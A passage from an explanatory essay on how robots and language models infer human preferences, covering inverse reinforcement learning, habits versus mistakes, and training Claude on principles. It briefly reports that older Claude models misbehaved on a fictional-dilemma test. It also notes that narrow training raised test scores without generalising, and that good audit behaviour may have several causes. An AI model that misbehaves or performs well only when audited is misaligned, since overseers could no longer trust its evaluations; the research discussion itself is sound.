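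The method assumes the instructions are correct. If a cook asks for tomatoes before onions purely out of habit, the robot will adopt the same order. Jeon and colleagues' formula would allow for a badly chosen instruction if we knew how often people choose badly.

### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

Instructions leave out what the speaker takes for granted, but a language model may be able to fill this in because it has learned from text by many people who take much the same things for granted. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to teach robots from demonstrations and instructions together. A demonstration shows how to do a task, while an instruction indicates what matters but is often vague. The language model uses the instruction to mark which parts of the state are relevant, which lets the robot learn from fewer demonstrations. If the instruction is ambiguous,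 the model uses the demonstration to clarify it. The method generalised well in simulation and on a real robot. For the woman who walks to the far café, the instruction "somewhere quiet" would mark noise as relevant and price as irrelevant, provided that someone had recorded the noise.

This helps clarify what she wants, but separating her wishes from her mistakes is harder. Ying and colleagues' system LIRAS came closer to doing that when it inferred a student's false belief. However, its agreement with human judges shows only that a language model can help reproduce common assumptions about people.

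Assumptions that most people share are still useful. Most people doubt that Steinhardt and Evans's long-term smoker really values smoking, and a language model could learn this assumption from what people write about addiction. The assumption is normative because it comes from outside his behaviour.

But the assumption is now in the training data, where its errors are hard to detect. More trips could never show whether a driver always passes her workplace out of habit or to collect a parcel. If a language model starts with odds of nine to one for habit, because that is how people usually explain such detours, the odds will still be nine to one after a thousand trips. Drivers collecting parcels will get the wrong help on every trip unless they say something.

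A language model may also miss mistakes that most writers share. If everyone orders cake out of habit and writes fondly about it, the model has little evidence that they would be happier with coffee. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as American and Indian participants did when they explained the same behaviour, the model's answer depends on whose text the developers used and how they trained it afterwards. A designer who sets β by hand makes a cruder assumption, but one that other people can see and dispute.

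Developers who train language models are in the demonstrator's position, since they have a goal in mind and must decide what to show the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training it on documents that set out the principles it should follow and the reasons for them also helped.

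One explanation is that similar examples fit many goals, including narrow ones that apply only to such cases, while a stated reason indicates which features of the examples matter. But the experiments measured how the models behaved, and a model could behave well in the audits for more than one reason. Anthropic also had to choose the principles, although writing them down lets people read and dispute the normative assumptions in them.
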